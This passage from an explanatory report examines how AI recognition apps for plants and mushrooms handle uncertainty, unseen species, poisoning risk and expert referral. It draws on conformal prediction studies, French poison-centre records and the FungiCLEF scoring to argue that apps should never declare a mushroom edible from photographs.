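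But it requires new finds to resemble the held-out ones. If the held-out photographs come from experienced recorders and the users are beginners who photograph only the cap, the share can fall below 90 percent. The cutoff, like a novelty threshold, needs resetting for a new region, season or model.

### An average that can hide the rare species

The 90 percent is an average over all finds. If common species make up 95 percent of finds and the list contains their true name 94 percent of the time, the average is still 90 percent when the figure for rare species is only 14 percent:

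0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 14% = 90%

The list never contains the true name of an unseen species, because the app only lists names in its label set. Suppose the developers calibrated the lists to contain the true name for 90 percent of finds, using known species only. If 5 percent of users' finds belong to unseen species, the lists contain the true name in 0.95 × 90 percent of cases, or 85.5 percent. The developers could loosen the cutoff to bring the average back to 90 percent, but that would also add more wrong names to the lists for unseen species.

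For rare species, one solution is to compute a separate cutoff for each species from its own held-out photographs. Every species in the label set then gets 90 percent coverage. But if a species has fewer than nine held-out photographs, the formula in step 3 gives a position beyond the end of the ranking. No finite cutoff can then guarantee 90 percent coverage, so the app has to put that species on every list.

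Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, looked for a compromise. Their first method divides each species' probability by its share of the training photographs. Suppose a common plant gets a probability of 40 percent and makes up 10 percent of the training photographs, while a rare one gets 5 percent and makes up 0.1 percent. The ratios are 4 and 50, so the rare plant goes on the list first. The developers then choose the cutoff on held-out photographs as before, and the 90 percent average still holds.

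Ding and colleagues prove that, if the probabilities and shares are exact, no other method with the same average list length gives better coverage when every species counts equally. They tested the method on Pl@ntNet-300K, a collection of photographs of 1,081 plant species. The last column of the table shows how many species had their name on the list for at most half of their test photographs.

| Method, aiming for 90% on average | Average names per list | Species at 50% or below |
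|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for all species | 1.57 | 421 |
| Probability divided by share | 2.57 | 180 |
| Separate cutoff for each species | 780 | 0 |

One extra name per list more than halved the number of badly served species, but one species in six is still badly served. These counts are rough because 69 percent of the species have fewer than ten test photographs. The separate cutoffs produce unusable lists.

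The second method mixes the common cutoff with each species' own. Giving the species' own cutoff 99 percent of the weight instead of 100 percent shortened the average list from 780 names to 7.6. The guaranteed average drops from 90 to 80 percent, although the actual average in the tests stayed close to 90.

Developers can also give chosen species extra weight. Ding and colleagues did this for 33 plants at risk of extinction. When one of these plants was the correct answer, the list of possible species included it more often. The lists became slightly longer, and coverage of the other species did not noticeably change. A mushroom app could do the same for poisonous species, provided they are in its label set.

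### Flora Incognita's thresholds

Flora Incognita uses simpler, fixed thresholds. According to Wanigasinghe and colleagues, the app gives no name if its best score is below 0.2, and more than one name if it is between 0.2 and 0.7. These thresholds are easy to build and explain, but unlike a conformal cutoff, they do not come with a stated chance that the true name is on the list.

The Alberta study shows roughly how well the rules work. Wanigasinghe and colleagues took 5,291 photographs of 119 species in small plots of grassland and forest, where they could not pick out the best-looking plants. They excluded 209 photographs, or 4 percent, because Flora Incognita's best score was below 0.2 and the app would not have answered. Among the rest, the first suggestion was the right species 79.2 percent of the time and the right genus 88.4 percent of the time. Giving only the genus would have removed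 more than two fifths of the errors, but would also have made every answer less specific.

Wanigasinghe and colleagues counted only the first suggestion, even when the app would have shown several, because they assumed that field technicians would be ill-equipped to choose a less likely name. Their study therefore does not show how often the true species was further down the list, or whether users would have found it there.

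Wrong suggestions had lower scores than correct ones in both apps, which supports using a threshold. But a threshold of 0.7 would not be equivalent in the two apps, because iNaturalist, the other app in the study, gave lower scores than Flora Incognita to both correct and incorrect suggestions.

### How people read scores and lists

Much of what is known about how users respond to these answers comes from anecdotes. Sexton (2018), in *Overuse of AI suggestions*, complained that inexperienced iNaturalist users were "just blindly selecting" the first name. In *AI bad fail* (2017), Matt Goff described finds, mostly mushrooms and especially from high school students, with "suspiciously precise" names based on limited photographs. Both writers identify other people's finds, so they see many mistakes and may overestimate how common mistakes are. Loarie explained that iNaturalist puts the broader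 group at the top to discourage people from going straight to the first species.

Users and staff have disagreed about whether to display scores. In *Identification Quality On iNaturalist*, an apparent staff member explained in 2019 that the site hid them because they did not measure confidence and people would be tempted to think they did. A user in *Computer Vision should tell us how sure it is of its suggestions* similarly said that a model being 75 percent sure is not the same as a person being 75 percent sure. The user who posted the ant scores argued that hiding them does more harm, because the first name on a bad list then looks the same as the first name on a good one. Both concerns seem justified. Showing scores only as broad categories, such as "likely" and "uncertain", might address them if the developers check how often the answers in each category are right.

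Ding and colleagues simulated an expert, who always picks the true name if it is on the list, and a guesser, who picks a name at random. If a list of four names includes the right one, the guesser is correct 25 percent of the time. Lists from the separate cutoffs worked well only for users who mostly behaved like the expert, while the shorter lists worked reasonably well for both kinds of user. Real users probably fall in between. The simulation also leaves out the effort of comparing names and the habit of taking the first one.

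### Asking for more evidence

If the photograph doesn't show the feature needed to identify the species, the app can ask for another and average each species' probability over all the photographs, as Flora Incognita does. In Alberta this raised Flora Incognita's accuracy from 79.2 to 80.9 percent. When Wanigasinghe and colleagues applied the same calculation to iNaturalist's scores, accuracy rose from 66.5 to 72.5 percent.

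The content of the photograph mattered more. For grasses and similar plants, Flora Incognita's accuracy was 32.5 percentage points higher on pictures with flowers or fruits than on pictures without them, and iNaturalist's was 50.1 points higher.

Adding photographs can make an identification worse. In an invented example, a user photographs a destroying angel with an app that can recognise both that species and the field mushroom. The app scores a picture from above as 70 percent field mushroom and 30 percent destroying angel, and a picture of the stem base as 10 and 90 percent. The averages are 40 and 60 percent, so the app answers correctly. If the user adds three more pictures from above with the same scores, the averages become 58 and 42 percent and the answer is wrong. In Alberta, averaging lowered the accuracy for 22 species in Flora Incognita and 19 in iNaturalist. It also tended to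 lower the scores even as accuracy rose, so an app that combines photographs needs thresholds set for combined scores.

An ordinary photograph of a fungus does not show some of the most useful evidence. The table shows three checks for white mushrooms with gills. A spore print is the coloured dust that falls from a cap left gills down on paper for several hours.

| Check | Field mushroom | Yellow stainer | Destroying angel |
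|---|---|---|---|
| Dig up the base of the stem | No sac | No sac | Sac |
| Cut the base of the stem | No bright yellow | Turns bright yellow | No bright yellow |
| Make a spore print | Dark brown | Dark brown | White |

These checks can reveal an unseen species when the photograph did not. If the app's candidates all belong to *Agaricus* and the spore print is white, every name on the list is wrong. This holds even if the app's database doesn't include *Amanita*. A dark brown print proves much less, because it fits the field mushroom, the yellow stainer and also species missing from the database.

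The best question for the system to ask is one whose answer would separate the remaining candidates. If only the field mushroom and the yellow stainer remain, a spore print will not help, but cutting the stem base could tell them apart. Questions about habitat are worth asking because they take the user almost no effort. Other checks take longer, and some may be impossible. A young button may not drop any spores, and someone who cut the mushroom above the ground has left the stem base in the woods.

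Collecting more evidence also takes time. Photographing the plants in an Alberta plot took 69 minutes on average, compared with an estimated 10 to 20 minutes for an expert to survey it by eye. An app should stop asking for more evidence when the remaining candidates differ only in their DNA or in microscopic features of their spores, as many webcaps do.

### Referring the find to an expert

A system should give no name when even the broader groups are uncertain, the list of candidates is too long to be useful, and the user cannot provide the missing evidence. This answer tells the user very little by itself, but it becomes more useful if the app forwards the photographs, place, date and rejected candidates to someone who can identify the organism.

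The experts' workload depends on how often the app refers finds to them. About 4 percent of Alberta photographs fell below Flora Incognita's lower threshold. If the same share of 100,000 finds went to experts, they would receive 4,000. At two minutes each, these would take about 133 hours, much of it in the few weeks of the mushroom season. An app can reduce this work by giving a genus or family when the user needs no more, and by requesting any missing photographs before it refers a find to an expert.

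Experts, too, may need more than photographs. In Alberta, the botanists refined about 11 percent of their field identifications after examining specimens in the laboratory. The app should therefore ask the user to keep the mushroom and dry it. If the species is undescribed, like the webcap from Funen, a taxonomist can examine the dried specimen under a microscope, sequence it and later use it to describe the new species.

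## How should an app respond when someone may eat the mushroom?

An app should not use photographs to tell anyone that a mushroom is safe to eat. It can suggest names, show poisonous lookalikes, and direct the user to someone who can examine the whole mushroom. Tests of mushroom apps have found frequent errors, and even a perfect score on any of these tests would not be enough evidence to decide to eat a mushroom.

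### What the poisoning records show

French authorities warned of mushroom poisonings in autumn 2026. Poison centres recorded nearly 500 cases in September and more than 200 in the first weeks of October, according to figures from Anses, the national agency for food and health safety, on the government advice page *Mushroom picking* (Service Public, 2026). Landais (2026) reported the combined total of 700 cases for the radio station RTL on 21 October, in *700 intoxications aux champignons depuis septembre*.

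In Nouvelle-Aquitaine, in the south-west, the Bordeaux poison centre recorded 211 cases in October, up from 74 in October 2025 (Leduc, 2026, *Cueillette de champignons*). Leduc blames recognition apps for the increase but does not report how many of the 211 people had used one. Service Public says more cautiously that wrong names from apps had contributed to the confusion "in some cases", without giving a number.

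Zhang reports that a family of three in Guizhou province, China, fell ill in July 2026 after an AI tool labelled their wild mushrooms non-toxic. This case is harder to check because Zhang names neither the tool nor the mushroom and cites no hospital or health agency. It is therefore unclear whether the species was missing from the tool's database or was included but misidentified.

The most detailed count of app use comes from Anses' *Surveillance saisonnière des intoxications accidentelles par des champignons en France métropolitaine* (2023), which covers 1,923 people who developed symptoms between July and December 2022. For 660 meals, the poison centres learned how the pickers had identified their mushrooms. The pickers had not consulted anyone or anything for 494 of these meals (75 percent). They had used an app for 19 meals (3 percent), which made 30 people ill.

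In 2021 the centres knew of only six such people. Apps had probably become more popular, but part of the increase may come from better recording, because the centres introduced a special questionnaire in 2022.

Even for the 19 meals, the records rarely show what the app did:

| Names on record | Meals | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The app's and an expert's | 3 | The app was wrong twice |
| Only an expert's | 5 | Poisonous species in three meals |
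| Only the app's | 2 | The app had named edible species |
| Neither | 9 | Unknown |

Only two meals therefore involve a documented app error. In one, the app confused a poisonous *Lepiota* with the edible parasol mushroom. In the other, the app confused the poisonous livid pinkgill with the edible fairy ring champignon.

Falling ill after using an app does not prove that the app was wrong, because edible mushrooms can also make people ill if they are old or undercooked. Experts identified the mushrooms from photographs for 377 of the meals in 2022, and they found edible species in 202 cases and poisonous ones in 175. (The summary of the Anses report has this the wrong way round and puts poisonous species in the majority.)

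The French figures for 2026 are also less unusual than the headlines suggest. Poison centres recorded about as many cases in September 2017 (493) as in September 2026, and more in October 2019 (1,157) and October 2022 (1,018). Totals for July to December ranged from 607 in 2016 to 2,025 in 2019. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Une hausse inquiétante des intoxications aux champignons* (2024) reports about 1,400 cases in 2023, and Anses's *Mushroom picking* (2025) reports 1,363 in the 2024 season. The totals do not show the steady rise one might expect if apps were a main cause.

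Cases in Nouvelle-Aquitaine tripled partly because there were few in October 2025. The region accounted for 17 percent of the poisonous meals in 2022. If it had the same share of the 1,018 cases in October 2022, it had about 170 that month, not far below the 211 of October 2026.

Weather explains much of the variation. *Intoxications aux champignons* (Le Quotidien du Médecin, 2022) reports that poison centres recorded only 126 cases in July and August 2022, and that Anses attributed the low number to heat and drought. Two months later the mushrooms were growing well and cases peaked.

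Good weather also brings out more pickers, which can lead to more poisonings. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Augmentation des intoxications aux champignons* describes one such season, with 493 poisonings in two weeks, compared with between 4 and 90 a week before that.

To isolate the effect of apps, researchers would need to know how many people ate wild mushrooms with and without an app's help, and how many in each group fell ill. Poison centres mostly hear from people who are already ill, so their records cannot provide these numbers. Apps may well have caused some of the cases in 2026, but nobody has published a count.

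### Tests on poisonous mushrooms

In a 2023 Australian study, Hodgson and colleagues tested three apps on the kind of photographs that reach a poison centre, using pictures of 78 specimens from the Victorian Poisons Information Centre and the Royal Botanic Gardens Victoria. Picture Mushroom correctly identified 49 percent of all specimens and 44 percent of the poisonous ones. Mushroom Identificator and iNaturalist each identified 35 percent of all specimens. Mushroom Identificator correctly identified the death cap 67 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for Picture Mushroom and 27 percent for iNaturalist.

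Those apps have changed since then. Leduc cites a 2026 study in *npj Science of Food* in which the best model still misidentified almost 15 percent of mushrooms. In Quesma's test of leading chatbots in autumn 2026, the best one misidentified 35 percent of photographs of edible and poisonous species. The tests used different mushrooms and different kinds of system, so the results do not show how much any one app has improved.

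These results do not show which errors involved species missing from the app's list. Testers would need each app's list to find out, and some developers do not even state how many species their app can name. The distinction matters because more varied photographs may help an app recognise a listed species, but developers must first add a missing one.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of danger because all errors count equally. If an app mistakes a death cap for a destroying angel, which is also deadly, nobody who trusts the app will eat the mushroom. If it instead calls the death cap an edible field mushroom, the user may eat it and die.

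### When is a mushroom worth eating?

Eating a mushroom makes sense only if the expected harm is smaller than the expected benefit. Let V be the value of the meal, H the harm of a poisoning, and p the chance that the mushroom is poisonous. The meal is worth eating if

p × H < (1 − p) × V

When p is small, this is almost the same as p < V / H. If the harm is 100,000 times the value of the meal, the chance of poisoning must be below 1 in 100,000.

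The harm depends on the species, so an app cannot use one threshold for all poisonous mushrooms. The next table shows an app's scores for a photograph of a white mushroom. The user values a good meal at 10 euros, a night of vomiting at minus 500 euros and a probable death at minus one million euros. All the numbers are invented.

| Species | Probability | Value if eaten | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
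| Field mushroom | 99% | +€10 | +€9.90 |
| Yellow stainer | 0.9% | −€500 | −€4.50 |
| Destroying angel | 0.1% | −€1,000,000 | −€1,000 |

The destroying angel has a probability of only one in a thousand, but it accounts for nearly all the expected harm. If it were missing from the label set, the last row would disappear, the calculation would give a gain of about five euros, and the app would recommend eating the mushroom.

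A meal also contains more than one mushroom. If each of 20 mushrooms has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of being poisonous, the chance that the meal contains a poisonous one is about 1 in 5,000. The real chance may be lower because mushrooms from one patch usually belong to the same species. But if someone photographs only one mushroom and cooks the whole basket, the app can't detect a death cap among the others.

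Unseen species alone can push an app over the limit. Suppose users submit 100,000 finds and 3 percent of them, or 3,000, belong to unseen species, as in the Danish data. A detector that catches 28 percent of these leaves 2,160. If the app gives an edible species' name to a tenth of the remainder, and a tenth of those are poisonous, it will call about 22 poisonous mushrooms edible, when the limit for 100,000 mushrooms was one. Both tenths are guesses, but the app far exceeds the limit even though the example assumes that it never misidentifies a listed species.

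### Why a test would need 300,000 mushrooms

Suppose an app calls n mushrooms edible in a test, and all of them are. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a perfect result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The developers can rule out a rate of p with 95 percent confidence if this chance is at most 5 percent. Solving

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

gives n ≈ 3 / p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After n cases without an error, the true rate is probably below 3 / n.

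| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed without an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

With a single error, the last number rises to about 474,000. Even a perfect score on the 78 Australian specimens would have ruled out only error rates above about 4 percent.

The test can include only mushrooms that the app labels as edible and that the developers did not use for training. The *FungiTastic* collection has 349,307 finds from about 20 years, which looks just large enough only before the other finds are excluded. The finds also need to be independent and similar to those of the app's users, and atlas records may meet neither condition. A new version of the app can make new errors, so the developers would have to repeat the test after each update.

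Nobody has tested human experts on 300,000 mushrooms either. In 2022, French poison centres recorded illness after 31 meals checked by a pharmacist, 14 checked by a mycologist from an association and 19 checked with an app. The three can't be ranked without knowing how many meals each approved, and some of these people may have fallen ill from undercooked edible mushrooms. Still, an expert with the mushroom in hand can smell it, cut it and check the whole basket.

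### How FungiCLEF penalises dangerous mistakes

Researchers have tried to build the cost of a mistake into the way they score recognition systems. In the 2024 FungiCLEF competition, Picek and colleagues used three measures. One was the ordinary error rate, where a system had to answer "unknown" for every species missing from its training data. Another counted only confusion between edible and poisonous species:

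| True species | System's answer | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous | Edible | 100 |
| Edible | Poisonous | 1 |
| Poisonous | Another poisonous species | 0 |
| Edible | Another edible species | 0 |

The final ranking used a third measure, the sum of the other two.

With these penalties, a system should choose the answer with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose it assigns a probability of 97 percent to the field mushroom and 3 percent to the destroying angel. Answering "field mushroom" has an expected penalty of 0.03 × 100, or 3. Answering "destroying angel" has an expected penalty of 0.97 × 1, or 0.97. The system should therefore answer "destroying angel", even though the mushroom is probably a field mushroom.

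The table gives the average cost per find on the edible–poisonous measure for all seven teams and the organisers' baseline:

| Entry | Average cost |
|---|---|
| upupup | 0.072 |
| IES | 0.081 |
| Etheredge | 0.082 |
| chirmy | 0.396 |
| TingTing1999 | 0.438 |
| Baseline | 0.651 |
| glhr | 0.651 |
| DS@GT | 1.604 |

DS@GT's entry did worse than a program that called every mushroom poisonous, since that program's penalty would be at most 1 per find. The team had technical problems with its submission and got better results after the competition.

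The scores also give an upper limit on how many dangerous mistakes each system made. They are based on about a fifth of the 22,412 test finds, or roughly 4,500. The leading entry's total penalty was therefore about 323, so it called at most three poisonous finds edible, compared with at most 29 for the baseline. This is a large improvement, but by the rule of three, even a perfect result on 4,500 finds would only rule out error rates above about 1 in 1,500.

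The teams kept their penalties low in different ways. IES, which ranked first overall, added a step that blocks the name of an edible species when there is a significant chance that the mushroom is poisonous. The team upupup trained its network to reduce the expected penalty directly. Its most accurate entry was wrong for 38 percent of finds, compared with 24 percent for Etheredge's. So a system can misname many mushrooms and still rarely confuse poisonous species with edible ones.

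However, a cost ratio of 100 to 1 is far too low for deciding what to eat. With that ratio, the system should call a mushroom edible whenever the chance that it is poisonous is below 1 in 101. Someone who ate ten mushroom meals a year, each with about that chance of being poisonous, could expect a poisoning about every ten years. With a ratio of 100,000 to 1, the system would have to be almost certain before it called anything edible, and few photographs could justify that certainty.

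Picek and colleagues also do not explain whether the measure counts the answer "unknown" as edible or poisonous, or what penalty applies when a poisonous species missing from the training data is identified as an edible one. They publish one average for all finds, so the results do not show whether any of the remaining dangerous mistakes involved such species.

In the example above, the system could express caution only through the species name, so the answer with the lowest expected loss was "destroying angel", even though its probability was 3 percent. A user who is given that name for every white mushroom will soon stop believing it. An app can instead give the most likely name and add a separate warning about the dangerous one.

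### Leaving out the edibility verdict

According to an expert whom Zhang interviewed, an AI tool first names a species and then looks up whether that species is poisonous. The verdict "edible" therefore applies to the user's mushroom only if the tool has named the species correctly.

An app that leaves out the edibility verdict avoids the most dangerous statement it could display, but the risk remains because a user who reads "field mushroom" can find out within seconds that field mushrooms are edible. The app should therefore state next to every name that a photograph cannot show whether this mushroom is safe to eat.

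An app that warns only about poisonous species can mislead users even if it never calls a mushroom "edible", because users will probably take a missing warning as approval. The app would often give an unseen poisonous species another species' name and so show no warning. A general warning on every answer avoids this, and the app can add a stronger one when it recognises a dangerous species.

Health agencies disagree slightly about whether apps should have any role. Service Public advises against eating mushrooms that a picker has identified with an app "alone", which still allows an app as one aid among several. Magali Labadie, who heads the Bordeaux poison centre, wants people to stop using apps entirely to check a harvest, according to Leduc. An app that gives no edibility verdict is consistent with Service Public's advice and comes close to meeting Labadie's.

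### Showing lookalikes that the app cannot recognise

An app can warn about a poisonous species without being able to identify it. The developers need a table that links each edible species to its dangerous lookalikes. When the app suggests "field mushroom", it also displays the entry for the destroying angel, even if its label set does not include that species. Each entry needs only a description and one or two good pictures, not training photographs.

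Poisoning records are a good source for such a table. Among the French cases of 2022, experts could compare what people had been looking for with what they had picked in 127 meals. Anses lists the most frequent confusions, including these:

| What people were looking for | What they had picked |
|---|---|
| Chanterelle | Jack-o'-lantern mushroom |
| Penny bun and its relatives | Satan's bolete, fly agaric |
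| Parasol mushroom | Death cap, panther cap, livid pinkgill |
| Field mushroom | Yellow stainer |
| Fairy ring champignon | *Inocybe* and *Clitocybe* species, brown roll-rim, livid pinkgill |

This list alone would be dangerously incomplete. For the field mushroom, it contains only the yellow stainer, which usually causes digestive trouble. Yet at least four people who believed they had field mushrooms developed the liver poisoning typical of death caps and destroying angels, and one of them died. The other person who died that season had been looking for horse mushrooms. Experts had no photographs from which to identify what either of the two people who died had eaten, so the confusion is missing from the table. The report does not link either death to an app. Developers therefore need to add deadly lookalikes from field guides and mycologists' experience, even if the local records contain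 no such case.

Each entry should include a feature that the photograph may not show. In China, people confuse a deadly white *Amanita* with an edible white termite mushroom. An expert in Zhang's report explains that the *Amanita* has a ring on its stem and a sac at the base. The termite mushroom has no ring and has a long root leading down to an insect nest. The same expert warns about a mushroom that resembles the oyster mushroom but glows in the dark, which a daytime photograph would not show.

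A lookalike table depends on the app's first suggestion being close enough to bring up the right entry. If the app calls a destroying angel a puffball, the user will see puffball lookalikes. Developers could reduce this problem by combining the entries for all likely candidates. The table also cannot include a species that scientists have not yet described or that has just arrived from another continent.

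Listing too many lookalikes is also risky, because people will scroll past the warnings if every answer comes with 15 of them. An app would probably work better if it showed the two or three most dangerous species first, with one check for each, and put the rest behind a link.

### Naming the region and its gaps

A notice saying which region the app covers and which poisonous species it lacks is of little use to a forager if it is in a menu that few people open. A full species list would be even less practical, since Anses reports more than 3,000 species of large fungi in France alone. The app can use the phone's location to state the most important gap in the answer itself, for example: "This app does not recognise 12 of the poisonous mushrooms recorded in this region."

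When the location is outside the region, the app could show only a genus or family. This would often disappoint users who photograph a common mushroom just across the border, but it is a reasonable default for foragers on holiday, who may mistake a local lookalike for a mushroom they know from home.

A regional list of poisonous species can also give users false confidence. If the app reports that it knows all the poisonous species in an area, users may conclude that a mushroom identified as any other species is harmless. The list contains only species that somebody has recorded there and found to be poisonous, so the app should avoid the word "all".

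### Sending people to the right expert

If someone wants to eat a mushroom whose identification is uncertain, the safest response is to refer them to an expert. In France, mycological associations and some pharmacists check harvests. The app can tell the user to take the whole mushroom to the visit, including the base of the stem, and to keep different species apart. Service Public recommends both, because fragments of a poisonous mushroom can otherwise end up among the edible ones. If no expert is available, the user should discard the mushroom.

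Someone who throws away an edible mushroom because of a false alarm loses only a meal, but false alarms have more serious consequences when the app sends people to an emergency service.

Calls to French poison centres rose sharply after Google introduced AI-written summaries in its French search results on 23 July 2026. Noovo Info's *«Manger du moisi, c’est grave?»* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, gives increases for July and August of 78 percent in Marseille, 51 percent in Bordeaux, 33 percent in Lyon and 22 percent in Toulouse. The increase in Marseille later reached 140 percent. In Paris, at least half of callers mentioned consulting Google or ChatGPT.

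Many callers had eaten something almost certainly harmless, such as a yoghurt one day past its date or a salad that had contained a slug. Jérôme Langrand, who heads the Paris centre, said that AI had frightened these people and given them the centre's number. The timing and the callers' own accounts support this explanation, but the report does not include a count of calls by cause, and none of its examples involves mushrooms.

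The extra calls can delay help for people in danger. The Marseille centre receives about 40 calls an hour between 6:30 and 10 p.m., and at night only one staff member answers the phone. Emergency doctors use the same line when a patient in a coma urgently needs an antidote. The centres' association has asked the health ministry for two million euros a year.

A popular mushroom app could add to this load. If 100,000 people used it in one weekend and 1 percent called a poison centre because of its warnings, there would be 1,000 calls, which would take 25 hours at Marseille's evening rate.

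An app should therefore ask whether anyone has eaten the mushroom before it displays an emergency number. The answers could look like this for users in France:

| Situation | What the app should advise |
|---|---|
| Nobody has eaten it | Ask a pharmacist or mycological association, or discard it |
| Someone has eaten it, and its identity is in doubt | Call a poison centre now, even without symptoms |
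| Someone has symptoms after eating it | Call a poison centre immediately |
| Someone is unconscious or has trouble breathing | Call 15 or 112 |

The second row needs particular care because symptoms of mushroom poisoning can take more than 12 hours to appear, and the patient's condition can then worsen quickly. To cope with the many calls they receive, French centres are considering a recorded message asking people without symptoms to call back during working hours. Someone who may have eaten a death cap should not wait, although the message would be sensible for calls about a slug in a salad. The centres could make an exception for wild mushrooms, and an app should never use the absence of symptoms to reassure anyone.

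### What apps can do well

Apps can help people learn. A name, even an uncertain one, gives a beginner something to look up, and comparing a find with its lookalikes teaches which features matter. Someone who has to turn the mushroom over, dig up the base and make a spore print will probably learn more than someone who is only given a name.

An app might also prevent poisonings among careless pickers. Suppose it recognises 60 of every 100 death caps, about as many as the two better apps did in the Australian test, and misidentifies the other 40 as edible species. If 100 people would have eaten their death caps without checking, the app prevents up to 60 poisonings. If another 100 would have thrown theirs away, it may lead up to 40 of them to eat a deadly mushroom. If all users trust the app, 40 percent of those who find a death cap will eat it, so the app reduces poisonings only if more than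 40 percent would have eaten it otherwise.

Nobody knows this share. The French figures from 2022 suggest that many people eat what they pick without consulting anyone, but they cover only people who fell ill, and most pickers may be more careful. Either way, an app that never calls a mushroom edible can still warn careless pickers, and it gives cautious ones less reason to abandon their caution.

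In an emergency, photographs of the mushroom may matter more than the app's answer. Poison centres in France can send pictures to a network of mycologists called Mycoliste, and a quick identification helps doctors choose the treatment. In 2022, photographs existed for 469 of the 1,064 meals of picked mushrooms, and the mycologists could identify the mushrooms in 377 of those 469.

People who use an app have presumably photographed at least one of their mushrooms, yet experts identified the mushrooms for only 8 of the 19 app-related meals. Even without knowing the species, an app could store every picture with its time and place, remind the user to photograph the whole basket before cooking, and make it easy to send the pictures to a poison centre. It could also ask when the user ate and when symptoms began, and tell the user to keep the leftovers.
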